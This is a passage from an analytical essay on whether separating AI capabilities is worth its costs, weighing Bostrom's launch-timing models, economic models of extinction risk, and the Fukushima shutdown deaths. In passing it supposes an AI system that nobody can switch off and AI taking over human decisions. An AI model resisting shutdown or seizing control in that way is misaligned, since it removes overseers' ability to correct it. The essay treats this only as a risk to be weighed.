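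Druzin and colleagues also note that critics of precaution often rely on Sunstein, who makes an exception for catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he accepts what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks of unknown probability. But his more recent work only partly supports their argument. In 2024 he wrote that strong protective measures are reasonable in such cases, but also that eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. His test still compares costs with benefits, but without precise probabilities. He also points out that Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops and an older one about nuclear power now look badly out of date.

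The legal argument is also less settled than its conclusion suggests. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's meaning is unclear, and that it may permit states to act without requiring them to. The International Court of Justice has declined to treat it as automatically shifting the burden of proof to whoever wants to do something risky. Even if states clearly had a duty to act, they wouldn't have to separate capabilities, since they could choose audits or safety research if those gave the same protection for less.

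McGinnis's comparison has a different flaw when someone uses it against separation. The benefits of AI as a whole may be certain, but separation would leave most of them in place. In the example with four rules, people still get 6 of the 10. The 4 they lose are largely discoveries that a more general system might have made, which are also speculative.

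## Whether the benefits given up are worth more

Even if those discoveries are speculative, some would save lives, and people who die before they arrive won't benefit. Premise 5 is that the benefits society gives up for separation, including lives saved, do not outweigh the protection it gets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long a leading advocate of reducing the risk of extinction, recently calculated how much of that risk might be worth accepting to get such benefits sooner.

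### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas critics of the race to build it often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease may die in surgery, but will die soon without it and could gain many healthy years if it succeeds. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will be dead within decades unless medicine changes radically. A superintelligence that shared human aims might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

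The comparison with surgery depends on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. A patient who dies in surgery loses only the rest of their own life. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, but this view doesn't count that as a loss.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone's risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

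(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

So someone who wanted only to maximise their expected years of life would accept a 97% chance that everyone dies.

This limit depends on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If people cared 3% less about each successive year, a rate Bostrom uses in several models, the limit would be about 44% even with 1,400-year lives. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, so he tries versions in which extra years gradually lose value. These versions support somewhat longer delays but don't change the overall conclusion.

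### How long to wait for a safer launch

Society could also launch superintelligence later, after researchers have made it safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and the risk of the launch falls by a fixed percentage of its current level each year. Another year of waiting is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers that risk by more than

the chance of dying during the year × the chance that a launch today would succeed.

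Suppose the risk is 50%. The right-hand side is then 2.5% × 50%, or 1.25 percentage points. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about 5 points and is clearly worthwhile. If research cuts the risk by only a hundredth, waiting removes half a point, and people would live longer on average by launching at once. Bostrom's formula gives these optimal delays:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
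|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. If research lowers the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it does so very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system is built, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore suggests developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice would fit well with a period in which only vetted researchers can use the full system, but not with a rule that prevents anyone from building it.

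People's interests also differ. Someone old or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not survive a delay, while someone young and comfortable can wait. Bostrom finds that the best launch date is earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off.

He doesn't draw policy conclusions from the models alone. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it might push the work into secret military projects or countries that care less about safety. A pause that came too early might also discredit a later one that was needed more. His analysis also leaves out future generations, and including them could reverse its conclusion.

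### Future generations and consent

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached a very different conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. According to his own later summary of the paper, even very long delays in technology can in theory be worth accepting if they lower the risk of existential catastrophe.

An invented example shows how far apart the two views are. Suppose humanity will last a million years if it survives the arrival of superintelligence. A hundred-year delay would take up at most one ten-thousandth of that future, so it would be worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. On the person-affecting view, nearly everyone who counts would die during those hundred years, so the same delay would be worthwhile only if it avoided an extinction risk of about 89%.

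In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects to Bostrom publishing the person-affecting analysis and leaving the other analysis for later. Bostrom can say that he is only exploring one view, but Häggström fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice. Häggström was just as uneasy about Bostrom's earlier claim in the opposite direction, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred million lives.

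Häggström's other objection is that a calculation of expected years of life leaves out the wish of many people alive today for humanity to continue after their own deaths. This objection would hold even if only people alive today counted. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

Even a modest concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk, which falls by a tenth each year. People would maximise their own life expectancy by waiting eight months, when the risk would be about 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

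Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree before anyone builds superintelligence would be too much, but asking for a solid majority would be reasonable. This is a fair demand when everyone's life is at risk, though delay raises the same problem, because patients whom faster AI development might have cured haven't agreed to wait, and the healthy would easily outnumber them in a vote.

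### What a delay costs in lives

The 97% figure compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, while separation may only make its benefits arrive later. To see how much this matters, suppose that separated systems eventually bring the same 1,400-year lives without any risk, and that one person in 40 dies each year until then. With a five-year delay, the calculation goes as follows:

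1. The share of people who survive the wait is e^(−5/40), or about 88.2%.
2. Each survivor can then expect 1,400 years, which adds about 1,235 years to the average.
3. People live 4.7 years on average during the wait itself, so the total is about 1,240 years.
4. An immediate launch gives (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which equals 1,240 when x is about 11.4%.

A five-year delay is therefore worth accepting if it avoids a risk of more than about 11%, and a twenty-year delay if it avoids a risk of more than about 38%. Both thresholds are far below 97%, so someone could accept Bostrom's view of whose lives count and still support a long delay to avoid a large risk.

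The death rate in this example is too high, though. Bostrom uses 1 in 40 a year because, at that constant rate, the average person lives 40 more years. Real death rates are low for the young and high for the old, so fewer people die in the next few years than the model assumes. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly one person in 130. The table shows how much risk a delay has to avoid at each rate.

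| Delay | If 1 in 40 die each year | If 1 in 130 die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| 20 years | 38.2% | 12.9% |

The lower rate is more realistic for short delays. Over twenty years it understates deaths somewhat, because people alive today would die at a rising rate as they age.

These limits are still high compared with what separation might achieve. In an earlier example, separation lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. On the person-affecting view, that would justify delaying 1,400-year lives by only three to ten months. If separation delayed an end to ageing by years for such a small reduction in risk, premise 5 would fail on this view.

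Most proposals for separation would delay much less than that. Suppose a group of medicines would prevent one death in a hundred (an invented figure), and restrictions on biology models delayed them by five years. About 3.1 million people would die because of the delay. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.04% chance of extinction has about the same expected death toll. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.6 percentage points would prevent about fifteen times as many deaths on average as the delay would cause, even without counting future generations.

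Separated systems might also make it less deadly to delay superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that specialised AI could produce treatments for ageing before anyone deploys superintelligence. He calculates that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten years. Separation that did not hold back medical research could therefore save lives and allow more time for safety work.

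### Longer lives and greater wealth

Separation could also make people poorer than they would otherwise have been. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, asks how much risk of extinction faster economic growth can justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year while it runs, but each year it also has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

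annual growth / annual risk > value of a year of life / a year's consumption.

With these figures the left side is 10. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the right side starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. Society should stop running the AI when the right side reaches 10.

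When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
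| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the left side would be only 5, and society should never start.

Jones then considers a one-time choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it, with all the risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The next table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

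| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because a person's wellbeing has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer life has no ceiling in the model. Jones says that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy to 200 years, which would justify a much larger risk.

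The lost benefits are much more likely to outweigh the added protection if separation delays medical advances than if it only slows income growth. This is a problem for supporters of separation, because they especially want to restrict AI capabilities in biology, which many medical advances depend on.

Caring more about the future can also make Jones's society accept more risk. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption and half the present death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91% when the discount rate is much lower. The birth rate in the model is fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster permanently, and every additional person counts. Jones is comparing AI now with no AI ever, which explains the apparent conflict with Bostrom's 2003 argument. If a delay could make AI safer, later generations could have long lives with less risk. Jones accepts that waiting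 may be best for society while the risk can still fall.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds such a wait to the model. In one version, AI brings 30% growth at an annual risk of 1%, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause benefits society only if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer, and either people discount the future only slightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In those cases it raises the value of the future by up to 3.27%. In the others it lowers that value by at most about 0.4%, because people have to wait for the growth. The model leaves out longer lives, so it would miss the main harm of delaying medicine.

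### A single loss and slower growth

How much income people lose to separation depends on whether it reduces output once or permanently slows growth. A single loss of 1% of a year's income costs the average American about $850. A fall in annual growth from 2% to 1.9% costs only about $83 in the first year, but incomes would be 4.8% lower after fifty years than with 2% growth, and 9.3% lower after a hundred.

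Separation that makes models more expensive to run causes roughly the same loss each year the rule lasts, and most of that loss stops when the rule ends. But if separation reduces the number of new ideas, it could slow growth, and the missed research would still be missing after the rule ended unless scientists caught up.

The higher Jones's γ is, the less the distant losses matter. With 2% growth, people in a hundred years will be about seven times as rich as people today. If γ is 1, a 9.3% loss hurts them as much as it would hurt anyone now. If γ is 2, it hurts them only as much as a 1.4% loss would hurt someone with today's income. A small permanent slowdown is therefore a weaker objection to separation than it seems from the percentages, unless it also slows progress against disease.

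### A stricter limit on risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare 1.75% growth in a world where people still make the important decisions with much faster growth after AI takes over those decisions. They argue that growth can't accelerate that much while people remain in charge, because human decisions would hold it back. Keeping AI systems separate so that people stay in control would therefore mean giving up most of the extra growth.

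In their main example, AI raises growth to 30% a year, people discount the future by 3% a year, and γ is 1.5. Society should then accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. The limit is about 45% if γ is 1 and about 0.001% if γ is 2. Even with γ at 1, a society facing a 10% risk would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove it.

The 0.28% limit is less secure than it looks because it depends on a very high value of life. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. With γ at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with about six in Jones's model. If we set the value to six and change nothing else, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a limit of about 16%. Their calculation also leaves out longer lives, which they acknowledge would make the gamble more attractive.

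The economic models give different levels of acceptable risk, but in all of them the level depends greatly on how much better off extra wealth makes people who are already rich. The models also compare having AI that transforms the economy with not having it, and giving up such AI is a much larger sacrifice than most separation schemes would require.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

There is empirical evidence from Japan that a precaution can cause deaths. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, all of the country's nuclear stations stopped operating. Fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) treated this rise as a natural experiment, because it resulted from the shutdown and not from a change in people's health. They found that people used less energy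 when it became more expensive, and that more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects them.

In a research brief based on the study, Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with those from the accident. The evacuation led to an estimated 1,232 deaths. Nobody had directly attributed any deaths to radiation, but projections put the eventual number at 130. The researchers say that if their estimates apply to the whole of Japan, higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did, which would mean more than 340 deaths a year.

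The finding that higher prices caused deaths is more certain than the conclusion that they caused more deaths than the accident did. That conclusion relies on extending the estimates to the rest of the country. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports the deaths in cold weather but no longer includes the comparison.

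It is also the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, because the accident had already happened. The shutdown was worthwhile only if it prevented enough harm from possible later accidents, and neither total measures that. Also, about nine in ten of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

Still, the study shows how easily people can overlook such deaths. An accident has identifiable victims, but nobody can say which of the people who died in a cold winter would have lived with cheaper heating, or which patients would have lived if a medicine had come sooner. Governments can sometimes prevent these deaths without giving up the precaution. Japan could have helped people pay for heating while the reactors were closed, and a government that restricts biology models could give medical researchers quick access to the full versions.

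### Waiting to find out

Defenders of separation can reply that a delay is easier to correct than a catastrophe. Aguirre relies on this when he says that almost everyone can still enjoy the benefits later. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) formally model a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Jones notes that delay can be the best choice in their model when some of the harm is irreversible.

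A simple example shows why. Suppose a general AI system is worth 100 if it is harmless and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 5%. Launching it now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

Waiting a year reduces the benefits by 10, to 90. If tests during that year reveal whether the system is dangerous, society launches it only if it is harmless, and the expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. An immediate launch would also have positive expected value, but less than waiting. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

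| Situation | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent, and waiting reveals the danger | 45 | 85.5 |
| Harm is permanent, and waiting reveals nothing | 45 | 35.5 |
| Society can reverse the harm, for a total loss of 50 | 92.5 | 85.5 |

Irreversible harm is a reason to wait only if people learn something in the meantime. Gans (2024), replying to Acemoglu and Lensman, argues that if regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, delaying its use also delays the discovery. Faster adoption may then be better, especially if society can withdraw the technology afterwards.

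Gans's argument is persuasive for ordinary harms, such as biased decisions or faulty advice, which people can notice and correct. It is much less persuasive for an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can switch off, because the first clear evidence might come too late. Separation is a compromise that lets people use limited systems and learn from their mistakes while researchers test dangerous combinations of capabilities under closer supervision.

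Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the harm it does to others. Rules that treat all sectors alike help but usually don't fully solve the problem, according to a summary from MIT's Shaping the Future of Work project. This supports stricter limits in subjects such as virology than in translation or accounting. In their model, if the damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

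Deaths during a delay are irreversible too, which is the weak point in the argument for waiting. Waiting leaves no options for the people who die in the meantime, though economists often describe it as a way to keep options open. In the example, waiting remains the better choice until the loss from waiting reaches about 53, more than half of what the system is worth. If many of the lost benefits are lives, a long delay could reach that point. Irreversibility therefore can't settle the matter by itself. Extinction would affect everyone, including all later generations, but the deaths during a delay, though fewer, are much more certain.

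Deciding as evidence comes in helps with both kinds of loss. Bostrom models a society that doesn't know how dangerous its system is and tests it repeatedly as safety work advances. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which does better than setting any launch date in advance. For separation, this would mean withholding a capability until tests show it is safe enough.

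Such a policy works only if the people in charge act on good results as well as bad ones. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If the people who control the launch are always healthy and not very old, they may keep preferring to wait a few more years, and their successors may do the same. A restriction meant to last five years would then deprive people of the benefits altogether. On Bostrom's assumptions, it would have been worth imposing only if it avoided a risk above 97%, not 11%.
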